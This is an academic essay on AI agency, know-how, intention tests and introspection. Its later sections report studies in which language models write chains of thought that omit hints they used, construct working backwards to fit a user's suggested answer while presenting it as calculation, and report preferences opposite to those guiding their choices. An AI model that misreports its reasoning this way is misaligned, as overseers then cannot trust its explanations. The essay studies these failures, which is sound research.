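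They argue that holding people responsible can still be justified if we treat responsibility as a skill. They say being a responsible agent is more like being a competent mountain biker than being lactose intolerant, because it takes constant practice. Other people's anger and gratitude are part of that practice. For example, a patient's distress may make the doctor check her next guess with a colleague, even if she never discovers what went wrong with the last one.

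Holding someone responsible works only if the reactions of others can hurt them. A machine feels no shame, and Vallor and Vierkant think this vulnerability is the main thing it lacks. The philosopher Dane Gogoshin has argued that a machine could count as a responsible agent if it reliably followed moral norms, which engineers might achieve without making it vulnerable. Vallor and Vierkant answer that the point of holding people responsible is to develop agents who understand moral reasons, not merely to improve behaviour. One difficulty for their view is that some people feel no shame either, and few would want to excuse all of them. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that such people are at least exposed to punishment and exclusion, but then they would be open to blame because of those consequences rather than because of remorse.

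Most philosophers who write about the responsibility gap agree that today's machines are not moral agents, though *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) notes the suggestion that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. For Vallor and Vierkant, the people around the machine must answer for what it does, which is difficult because there are so many of them. Suppose a patient uploads her test results and an automated system gets the diagnosis wrong. The doctor who checks samples of its output has never met her, and neither have the engineers. If one doctor had invented and built the system and were its only user, the patient would know whom to ask, even though that doctor might have no more idea than anyone else why it went wrong.

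## Whether a learned policy has know-how and purposes

Even if only people can answer for an automated diagnosis, we can still ask whether a system that gets one right knows something about diseases or merely produces outputs that match the right answers. We can also ask whether it is aiming at a correct diagnosis or only reacting to test results, as a knee reacts to a doctor's hammer. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to answer both questions without asking the system anything.

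### Tacit knowledge

Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and is nearly always right. Its behaviour may fit the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats and fit equally well the rule that animals with slit pupils are cats. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses this case to show how little we learn from behaviour fitting a rule. At the other extreme, an old-fashioned question-answering program might store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and look it up when someone asks, but neural networks have no such store of sentences.

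In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described something in between, *tacit knowledge*. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some structure inside it makes its behaviour follow the rule without containing a statement of the rule. This helps with a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about grammar. Many sets of rules describe a speaker's sentences equally well, so fitting her sentences isn't enough to make a set the one that guides her. Davies can answer that the causes inside her determine which set guides her, and experiments can investigate those causes.

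Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding explains them with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires the network's inputs and outputs to stand for something. Budding thinks language models easily meet this condition because they take in and produce words.

The main condition is *causal systematicity*, which requires a single mechanism inside the network to be at work whenever the network completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. A network could instead have memorised each sentence separately, with one connection for "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and another for "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The two networks might give identical answers, but engineers could tell them apart because altering the shared mechanism would change every answer about the tower, while altering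 one memorised connection would change only one.

*Syntactic structure* requires all the sentences about the tower to share some physical feature that triggers this mechanism, such as a unit that becomes active whenever the tower is mentioned. Davies thought that neural networks fail this condition if they represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, because the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If sentences about coffee share no such feature, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them all.

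Budding replies that this condition is too strict. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that sentences with similar meanings need only be close together in this numerical space. This change is reasonable, because the shared feature was meant to activate the right mechanism, and closeness might do that too. But closeness is not enough by itself, because sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin are probably fairly close together, and the network has to treat them differently. We still need evidence that the network uses one mechanism to process sentences about one landmark.

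Budding takes this evidence from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on early language models. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it could no longer complete a sentence correctly, then restored the activity piece by piece to see what brought back the right answer. Certain modules in the middle layers mattered most. These seemed to work like a dictionary, taking in a name such as "Space Needle" and supplying facts about it. The researchers then changed an entry, for instance so that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The change usually carried over when they reworded the prompt, and it mostly left unrelated facts alone. After a similar edit placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

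We would expect this if one mechanism handled all the sentences about the tower, but not if the model had memorised them separately. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or disturbed unrelated facts, perhaps because the same units help to represent many different things. More seriously, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. A successful edit therefore does not show that the model stored the fact there, since the edit may have left the original mechanism alone and overridden its output later on. Still, if one edit changes the answers to many paraphrases, those paraphrases probably do pass through some common point in the network.

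Some philosophers doubt that tacit knowledge is really knowledge. Gareth Evans pointed out that a belief can serve many different purposes. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or feed it to an enemy. A speaker's tacit grasp of grammar does little except help her to form and understand sentences. Budding sets this dispute aside. The Brandenburg Gate example suggests that an edited fact is somewhat more like a belief than tacit grammar is, because it affects how the model describes a walk as well as which city it names, though in both cases the model only produces text.

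Davies's conditions could apply to ways of acting as well as to knowledge that isn't know-how, such as knowing where the Eiffel Tower is. In a chess network, researchers could look for a single mechanism that responds to an exposed king in positions that otherwise look different. An intellectualist could say that this mechanism holds knowledge of a fact about how to play, while an anti-intellectualist could say that it is part of what gives the network its ability. Either way, the network would have more than a memorised list of moves.

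The network might be unable to state such a rule even though researchers can. Budding distinguishes a rule that is hard to find, because nobody can read it off the network without special tools, from a structure that guides behaviour but that nobody could describe even in principle. Ryle required only that someone could in principle state why a performer tends to succeed, so a rule that is hard to find would meet his requirement.

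### Skills and habits

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, start from how a system acquires its abilities. A pane of glass needs no practice to be disposed to break, but a trained dog had to practise sitting on command and will lose the ability if its owner stops giving the command. Following Ryle, Kasirzadeh and McGeer then divide practised abilities into habits and skills. Reciting the alphabet is a habit, because a child does much the same thing every time. A mountaineer has a skill, because she is, in Ryle's words, "still learning", and has to adapt to each new slope using what she learned from the last one.

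By this test, a chess program that follows rules written by its programmers is like the pane of glass. If an opponent beats it repeatedly with the same strategy, it will not develop a defence. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think systems trained by reinforcement learning are different, because they acquire their abilities by trying things and receiving feedback. A system that has learned to balance a pole has something like a habit, and one that has learned to play Go has something closer to a skill.

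They call these abilities "blended" because the abilities differ from human skills. Engineers can copy a trained system in one go, while every human beginner has to practise. A trained system does not get rusty, tired or nervous. But a simple system may fail after slight changes in conditions that would not trouble a person, and even advanced systems adapt less easily than a driver getting used to the other side of the road.

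Kasirzadeh and McGeer say that people practise by *intentionally* doing something close to what they want to be able to do. AlphaZero began with random moves, which are hard to see as intentional attempts at good chess. If practice must be intentional, we cannot say that such a system practises until we have shown that it acts intentionally. It seems better to drop the requirement, because babies babble before they intend to say anything, and babbling still helps them learn to speak.

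The idea that a skilled agent is still learning causes more trouble. Engineers often stop adjusting a network's parameters when training ends, after which the network learns no more from its defeats than the hand-written program does. By Ryle's standard, AlphaZero would have had a skill during training and lost it before it played Stockfish. That can't be right, because a concert pianist whose injury prevented her from ever improving again could still play skilfully tonight, provided she could adjust to an unfamiliar piano or a conductor who rushed.

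Kasirzadeh and McGeer discuss a related objection, that an exact physical copy of a skilled person would have her skills without ever having practised. They answer that living creatures keep their abilities only through practice. This is true, but they agree that trained networks are different, so a history of practice is a poor guide to whether a network has a skill now. How well the system copes with situations it has not met may be a better guide. Some hand-written programs also do well by that standard. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat judged positions largely by rules people had written, and it could outplay any human in positions nobody had seen.

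Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether a trained system could respond to *reasons*. Ryle thought an intelligent person applies standards to what she does, rather than merely meeting them. A system might learn from its losses that one strategy works better than another without understanding why. Kasirzadeh and McGeer suspect that this is a difference of degree, and that a system with enough sensitivity to its circumstances would have to represent its reasons explicitly. The catching experiments give some grounds for doubting that explicit representation is necessary, because the fielders responded very precisely to the angle of their gaze while holding false beliefs about it.

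### Acting with and without a forecast

A system could be good at bringing about a result without aiming at it. One way to look for an aim is to ask whether the system predicts the results of its actions. A model-free policy, such as the one that stops at a red light, does not predict them. A *model-based* system predicts what each possible action would lead to and compares the results, as AlphaZero does when it searches through positions.

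The difference between planning and following a learned tendency matters when circumstances change. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned by trial and error to turn left at a junction because its charger is on the left. Engineers move the charger to the right and update the robot's map. If the robot plans its route from the map, it can turn right the next time it needs charging. If it has only a learned tendency to turn left at that junction, it will probably keep turning left until enough wasted trips have changed the tendency.

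Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. On Davidson's causal account of reasons, the system's forecast could serve as the belief, and the value it gives to the predicted result as the desire. AlphaZero could then make a move for a reason without being able to state it, though Davidson himself held that nothing can have beliefs without having the concept of belief.

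Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), describes agency as a profile rather than something a system simply has or lacks. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it can plan for the long term, and whether it can act for reasons. AlphaZero would presumably score high on planning within a game and very low on its effect on the world. A profile is more informative than a yes or no, but it leaves open how much of each feature a system needs before its behaviour counts as action.

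Ashton and Franklin argue that even a model-free system can act with intent. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which someone intends to cause a result if she wants the result, believes that her act might cause it, and acts because of that belief. They say that a system could be said to want a result if training rewards it for that result. Training also makes an action more probable if it brought about the result more often than the alternatives did. The system then takes that action because of its past success, which they suggest might stand in for acting on a belief.

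They admit that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, because a model-free system cannot predict what its action will do. They therefore consider another of Duff's tests, under which an agent intends an effect if it would regard its action as a failure without that effect. Many systems trained by reinforcement learning estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation. If a system expects a reward of 8 and receives 0, the gap is something like disappointment. Such gaps often drive learning during training. But after training, a system may choose its actions without using these estimates, and then nothing in it registers the failure.

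Ashton and Franklin also compare model-free behaviour to human habits, which can be intentional even though people do not plan each act. But the philosopher they draw on, Markus Schlosser, thinks that a habitual act is intentional only if the person has consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A model-free system may never have decided anything, unlike a woman who locks her door without thinking but once decided to keep burglars out.

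They suggest that such a system may have intentions only when we consider it together with the environment that trained it. A reward for stopping at red lights and a penalty for going can produce the same policy. Oddly, on this view, two identical machines could stop at the same light with different intentions, one to gain the reward and the other to avoid the penalty, and nothing they did afterwards would reveal the difference.

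### Networks that learn to look ahead

A network can learn to look ahead without a built-in search, which blurs the contrast between the two kinds of system. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, without the program's separate search. In certain positions, the network's choice of move depended unusually heavily on activity representing the squares involved in later moves. Where the network found a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

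Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a network trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers could tell from the network's activity which routes it was going to push the boxes along, and when they altered this activity, the network followed different routes.

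"Model-free" therefore describes how engineers designed and trained a system, not necessarily what the system learned to do. If acting for reasons depends on looking ahead, as Butlin proposes, we may have to examine a network's internals to find out whether it can look ahead. These results also help Ashton and Franklin's case, since some systems with model-free training represent what their actions will lead to. But both studies concern games with fixed rules, where looking ahead is especially useful, and the chess result comes from selected positions. They do not show that every network trained this way looks ahead, and the red-light policy does not.

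### Whether the agent would still bother

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for intention based on what an agent would do in other circumstances. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and gets the floor wet. She intends the growth because she would not water the plants if they were certain to grow anyway. Wetting the floor is only a side effect, since she would still water them if the floor were certain to get wet anyway.

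More exactly, an agent that does *a* intends an outcome *o* if there is some alternative, *b*, that would be at least as good for the agent if *o* were certain to happen anyway:

value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with *o* guaranteed

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, losing the garage is worth −30, and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 100 − 30 = 70 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. To apply the test, we guarantee each outcome in turn and see whether doing nothing becomes worth at least 70.

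| Outcome guaranteed | Value to Bob of doing nothing | At least 70? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob gets the payout | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| The garage burns down | 100 − 30 = 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's car is a wreck | 0 | No | No |

Bob intends to lose his garage because that is how he gets the money, though he does not want to lose it for its own sake. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

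People sometimes act for several reasons, so the full definition allows an agent to intend a set of outcomes. Suppose Alice gives money to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill. Each benefit is worth 5 to her and the donation costs 6, so giving is worth 15 − 6 = 9. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 5. If two were guaranteed, it would be worth 10, which is more than giving. Each of the three benefits belongs to a pair that passes the test, so she intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter that she does not care about. The definition excludes it by counting only sets that would fail the test if anything were removed.

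This version of the test requires us to know what the agent values and believes. Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour alone, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently if that outcome were already guaranteed. They prove that the two versions give the same result for an agent that always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

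The behavioural version has been applied to a system that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and when researchers put it directly in front of the system, the system still ran to the right-hand end. By this test, which does not require a system to report its aim, it had not been running there to get the coin. A second system, trained with the coin in many different places, did change course when the coin moved, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

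The behavioural test attributes intentions too freely. A thermostat would leave the heating off if the room were certain to stay warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may cover any system that adapts its behaviour, but say that the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe the system as choosing what is best for it. This does not clearly exclude the thermostat, because it does its one job very well.

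The test can also go wrong with language models, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed changes the text it responds to. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. On a naive reading of the test, GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the request named the explosive, or that the new wording made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either explanation is more plausible than a wish to teach the user, but the behavioural test cannot distinguish between the three.

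### How close to the most it could do

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what an agent does with everything else it could have done. They want to help investigators decide whether a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian behaved as if it were trying to. For a given situation, they calculate the lowest and highest probabilities of a collision that any reasonable way of driving would have produced. They then see where the car's actual policy falls between the two. The *intention-quotient* is

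(actual probability − lowest probability) / (highest probability − lowest probability)

It is 0 if the car does all it can to avoid the collision and 1 if the car does all it can to cause it. The difference between the highest and lowest collision probabilities is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much the car's choices matter.

Suppose that on a dry road, the probability of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1 with the best driving, 0.9 with the worst, and 0.74 with the car's policy. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention-quotient is (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8. Now suppose the road is icy, so that the lowest probability is 0.8, the highest is 0.9, and the car's policy gives 0.89. The quotient rises to 0.9, but this high value means very little because the scope of agency is only 0.1 and the car would probably have hit the pedestrian whatever it did.

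Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated a car hitting a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocked the view. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5 before counting a collision as evidence of intention. The car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope was 0.18, both too low, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the slipperiness of the road, the caution of the pedestrian and the presence of the truck. Over 21 versions of the scene, the average quotient was 0.86 and the average scope was 0.52, which they counted as evidence of intention. A second driving policy, in the same kind of test, had a quotient of 0.14, which they counted as evidence that it did not intend to hit anyone. A third had a quotient of 0.53, and they could not reach a conclusion about it even after 100 versions of the scene.

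This test attributes too much intention when an outcome is a side effect. If Bob's fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, and the car would otherwise have been safe, his intention-quotient for destroying it is 1, the highest possible. But he was not trying to destroy it, and the test of Ward and colleagues gives the right answer. A badly trained car that cannot recognise pedestrians might also get a high quotient for hitting them because it never brakes for them. Testing it in more situations would not help, since it would drive the same way in all of them.

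The quotient can also be too low, because someone who tries hard to hit a target but aims badly may do little better than someone who isn't trying. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the agent's beliefs, and claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires an accurate model of the agent's surroundings, which nobody has for many real situations. Even their simple street scene had about 120,000 possible states.

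### Information that may not guide the choice

Instead of judging a system by its behaviour, researchers can look inside it, often with a *probe*, a small program trained to read some piece of information from a network's internal activity. Information may be present in a network without affecting what the network does, just as the warmth of a car's bonnet is a sign that the engine has been running but does not drive the engine. So if a probe can read a robot's location from its network, this does not establish that the robot knows where it is and acts on that knowledge.

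Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this possibility in a simple game. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At every step it saw the whole grid as text, wrote out some reasoning and moved one square. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 games.

They trained probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and tested them on situations not used in training. Before the model began to reason, the probes were always right about the key and the door. They identified the exact square only 35 per cent of the time but were within one square 96 per cent of the time. After the model had reasoned, they were right about the key and the door about 89 per cent of the time and within one square only 61 per cent of the time.

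The researchers also estimated how much the model valued being in each situation from the moves it made. This let them calculate a *belief-action gap*, the value the model lost by not making the move that was best given what the probes read from its activity. Suppose the probes give a 75 per cent chance that the model is on one square and a 25 per cent chance that it is on another. Moving right would be worth 4 on the first square and nothing on the second, so its average value is 0.75 × 4 = 3. Moving up would be worth 1 on either square. If the model moves up, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2.

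The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. So reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with the information in its activity. The probes could read that information less precisely after reasoning, so the improvement does not seem to come from a clearer representation of the grid.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the estimate of what the model valued. That estimate predicted only 29 per cent of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45 per cent of those it made after reasoning, when guessing among four directions would give 25 per cent. In a related experiment with a four-room grid, the researchers used the same kind of internal activity to predict the *best* moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45 to 96 per cent. This suggests the activity contained much better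 information about what to do than the model's behaviour reflected. But the best moves would be easier to predict in any case, because they follow a regular pattern and the model's choices were partly random.

Three mistakes show the problem more directly. In each, the model moved into a wall, although it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked about the same situation separately. The model may have worked this out only when asked, so even these cases do not prove that it ignored what it knew when it moved.

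The researchers also tried to change the model's choices by adding a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases. The written reasoning clearly influenced the model's behaviour strongly.

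Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers chose a place in the network where they could use the activity to predict fairly well how decisive the model was. Pushing the activity there towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than an equally large push in a random direction. Replacing all the activity over up to 12 words or word pieces with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8 per cent of cases.

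Okcu and colleagues caution that these failures do not show that the model didn't use the information, since other changes might have worked. Another reason for caution is that they could read only how decisive the model was from that place, not which move it favoured, so it is not very surprising that changes there seldom controlled the move. In the Sokoban study, by contrast, the researchers read the planned route itself, and changing it changed what the network did.

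Reading information from a network does not show that the network has know-how. Ryle's stupid chess player has memorised every maxim that a good player needs, but he still plays badly because he cannot apply them. On Davies's account of tacit knowledge, the structure that carries the information must also help to produce the behaviour.

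## Whether trained systems' reports match what drives their behaviour

A language model can explain its behaviour fluently and sensibly without using anything that led to that behaviour, just as a network can hold information that it does not act on. Researchers check for this by comparing the explanation with the behaviour and, where they can, with the activity inside the network.

### How a report arises

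Suppose a language model chooses one of two hotels and someone asks it why. The same network produces the choice and the answer, but the factors that led to the choice need not influence the answer.

The network could instead draw on general knowledge. Its training text contains many explanations of how people choose hotels, so it can mention price and location whether or not they affected this choice. It could also draw on its own earlier text. If the conversation shows that it passed over a cheap hotel for a quiet one, it can infer that noise mattered, as any reader of the conversation could.

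A report is *grounded* only if the internal state that drives the behaviour also causes the report. A report based on general knowledge or rereading can be accurate without being grounded. A report is *faithful* if it matches how the system behaves. If a model says it prefers clean hotels and is right only because almost everyone does, its report is faithful but not grounded. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both grounded and faithful.

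### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute network that imitates the model but is easier to interpret, and used it to work out which patterns of activity contributed to the answer. The model reached 95 by combining the results of two parallel routes. One estimated the total by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, because the model had in effect memorised that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5.

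The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers had found a different one inside the model. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

The researchers also checked that the patterns they had found affect what the model does. In another task, the model completed a journal citation, working out the year partly by adding two numbers that ended in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "6 and 9" with the one for "9 and 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. Šekrst and Geld point out that the patterns belong to the substitute network, so conclusions about the original depend on how well the substitute matches it. Observing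 the effects in the original model reduces this worry but does not remove it.

The model correctly described itself as adding 36 and 59, and was wrong only about its method. It resembles the fielder, who knows he is catching a ball but has a false theory of how he does it. Other language models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, and they propose that these models add much as one adds hours on a clock face. They did not ask the models for explanations, but a model that worked this way would also be wrong if it claimed to have carried the 1.

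### Working that leaves out the hint

Claude explained its addition after it had answered. A chain of thought might be more reliable, because it comes before the answer and can influence it. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, but picks A when they add the line "Hint: A". If its answers are otherwise stable, the hint changed the answer. If the chain of thought argues for A without mentioning the hint, it has left out part of what led to that answer.

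*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two early studies that gave reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models could use this reasoning to rationalise answers they had based on superficial cues in the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answer did not depend on the written reasoning in those cases.

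In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer, also leave out hints they have used. Later results are mixed. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of three reasoning models found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the study tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

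This difference makes it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1 omitted the helpful hints because it was unable to report hints. It may mention a hint mainly when it has to deal with a conflict between the hint and the rest of its working. People also tend to explain why they rejected bad advice, but may not mention good advice that confirmed what they were about to do. However, someone who relied on the working to find out what had influenced the model would miss nearly all the helpful hints.

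Similar problems arise without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary test questions and found unfaithful stated reasoning there too, including in reasoning models, though they generally did better. One sign is that a model contradicts itself across a pair of questions. It might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot have settled the answer on its merits.

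A hint the model doesn't mention is still a cause of its answer, but it may not be the model's motivating reason, just as the position of the stockings was probably not the shoppers' reason for choosing a pair. If the model treated the hint as evidence that A was correct, the model left its reason out of its working. If the letter A in the prompt merely made "A" a more probable output, there may have been no such reason to leave out. A test that only adds and removes hints can't distinguish these two cases.

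The Anthropic researchers compared Claude's written working with its internal activity on two problems. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. Its working matched its internal activity, and it reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested. In the other, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user said that he had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated this, but the researchers could see from its internal activity that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When they changed the user's suggestion, the working changed to fit. So the same model can write working that leads to its answer and working constructed backwards from an answer, and the two can look equally sound.

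### Preferences learned from choices

A hint test shows that something influenced the answer, but not how much. Plunkett's team could measure the size of the influence because their models' choices followed hidden numerical weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters anyone can inspect and alter, and tested the models at different stages of training.

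They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between things of one kind. Gregor Samsa chooses washing machines, for example, and Prometheus chooses hotels. Each character has five randomly generated weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the things on offer. The character prefers whichever option has the higher value of

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's value on feature i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that feature can take. The fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, so that miles and decibels become comparable. The formula multiplies each fraction by its weight pᵢ, and the Σ adds the five results.

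In one of the experiment's questions, Prometheus chooses between two hotels. Hotel A is closer to the city centre, larger, better rated, quieter and newer than Hotel B. The table below uses these two hotels, but the weights and the ranges behind the scaled values are made up for illustration. For instance, if distances run from 0 to 10 miles, a hotel 2.8 miles from the centre scores 0.28.

| Feature | Hotel A, scaled | Hotel B, scaled | Weight behind the choices | Weight the model reports |
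|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 0.28 | 0.49 | 100 | −100 |
| Room size | 0.86 | 0.76 | −50 | 50 |
| Guest rating | 0.75 | 0.525 | 40 | 80 |
| Noise | 0.14 | 0.32 | 50 | −50 |
| Age of building | 0 | 0.10 | −20 | −20 |

Under the weights that drive this Prometheus's choices, Hotel A scores 28 − 43 + 30 + 7 + 0 = 22 and Hotel B scores 49 − 38 + 21 + 16 − 2 = 46, so he chooses B. These weights mean that he likes noise, small rooms and being far from the centre. The reported weights are what most people would guess about a hotel guest. They give A 68 and B 13, so they wrongly predict that he would choose A.

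During training, the model saw only which option each character chose, never the weights. The researchers then gave it new choices and worked out which weights best accounted for its answers. In separate conversations, they asked it to report the weights as numbers. They scored its decisions by the correlation between the weights it used and the character's true weights, and its faithfulness by the correlation between the weights it used and the weights it reported. (In the example above, that second correlation is about −0.6.)

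The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose long before it could report. After 1,000 training steps, its decision score was 0.82 but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the decision score had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The weights were random, so it could not have guessed them from common sense, and it could not have inferred them from its earlier choices, because those were in other conversations. The training on choices must have given it something it could also use in its reports.

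Betley and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar for broader habits. Plunkett and colleagues report that Betley's team trained models on examples of behaviour with a consistent tendency, such as risk-taking or caution. The models could then report which tendency they had, although nothing in the conversation indicated it.

The two checkpoints are a problem for the view that a choice is an agent's own only if the agent can accurately report what it gave weight to. On that view, most of the model's choices would not be its own at step 1,000 but would be at step 3,000, although its choices had changed far less than its reports. One could reply that something in how the model made its choices also changed, as the researchers found, and that this change made the choices its own.

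### Whether choices and reports share a cause

Highly faithful reports may still not be grounded in what drives a model's choices, because training might have stored each preference in two forms, one that drives the choices and one that supplies the reports. Plunkett's team could not rule this out for GPT-4o, but it could be checked in Qwen3.

The 32-billion-parameter model passes its input through 64 layers in sequence. Training had added a small set of adjustments to each layer, so the researchers could remove these adjustments from one group of layers after another and see where the choices and reports broke down. At the later checkpoint, they broke down five or six layers earlier in the network than at the early checkpoint. The researchers suspect that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it appears early enough.

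Where a network stores a preference seems to affect whether it can report that preference, even if it can choose well either way. In an experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers, the model could not report its preferences faithfully when researchers trained all its layers. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below.

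For a more direct test, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned to choose for the same new character, but one started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. All of the models chose well, but only those that started from the late checkpoint reported accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the new training contributed to choosing and to reporting.

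The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. In the accurate reporters, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

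This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices can share a cause, because switching parts on and off tests causes and not just correlations. But every model that reported accurately in these pairs had started from the late checkpoint, so some other effect of longer training may explain part of the difference. Across the 100 characters within the early checkpoint, reports were slightly more accurate for characters whose choices and reports shared more parts, but the correlation was weak (0.197).

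The measure also cannot establish that an individual model reports accurately, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be "a correct confabulator", which reports the right weights through a process unrelated to its choices. Similarly, a person who always explains her purchases by their price, and does buy whatever is cheapest, could be right without having noticed what drives her choices.

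### How far the result extends

The preferences in this experiment belong to Prometheus and Gregor Samsa, not to the model. An actor can describe Macbeth's motives without sharing them. Accurate reports about the characters therefore show that the model can report what governs its choices while it plays a part, but not that it can report aims of its own, if it has any. A system that often answers as a particular character, such as a helpful assistant, may still be able to report what drives much of its behaviour.

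Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well as the largest one but did not learn to report accurately the weights they used. The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness scores, whereas guessing would produce a score near zero. Like the model in the hotel example, they tended to report weights opposite to the ones they used. The researchers do not know why.

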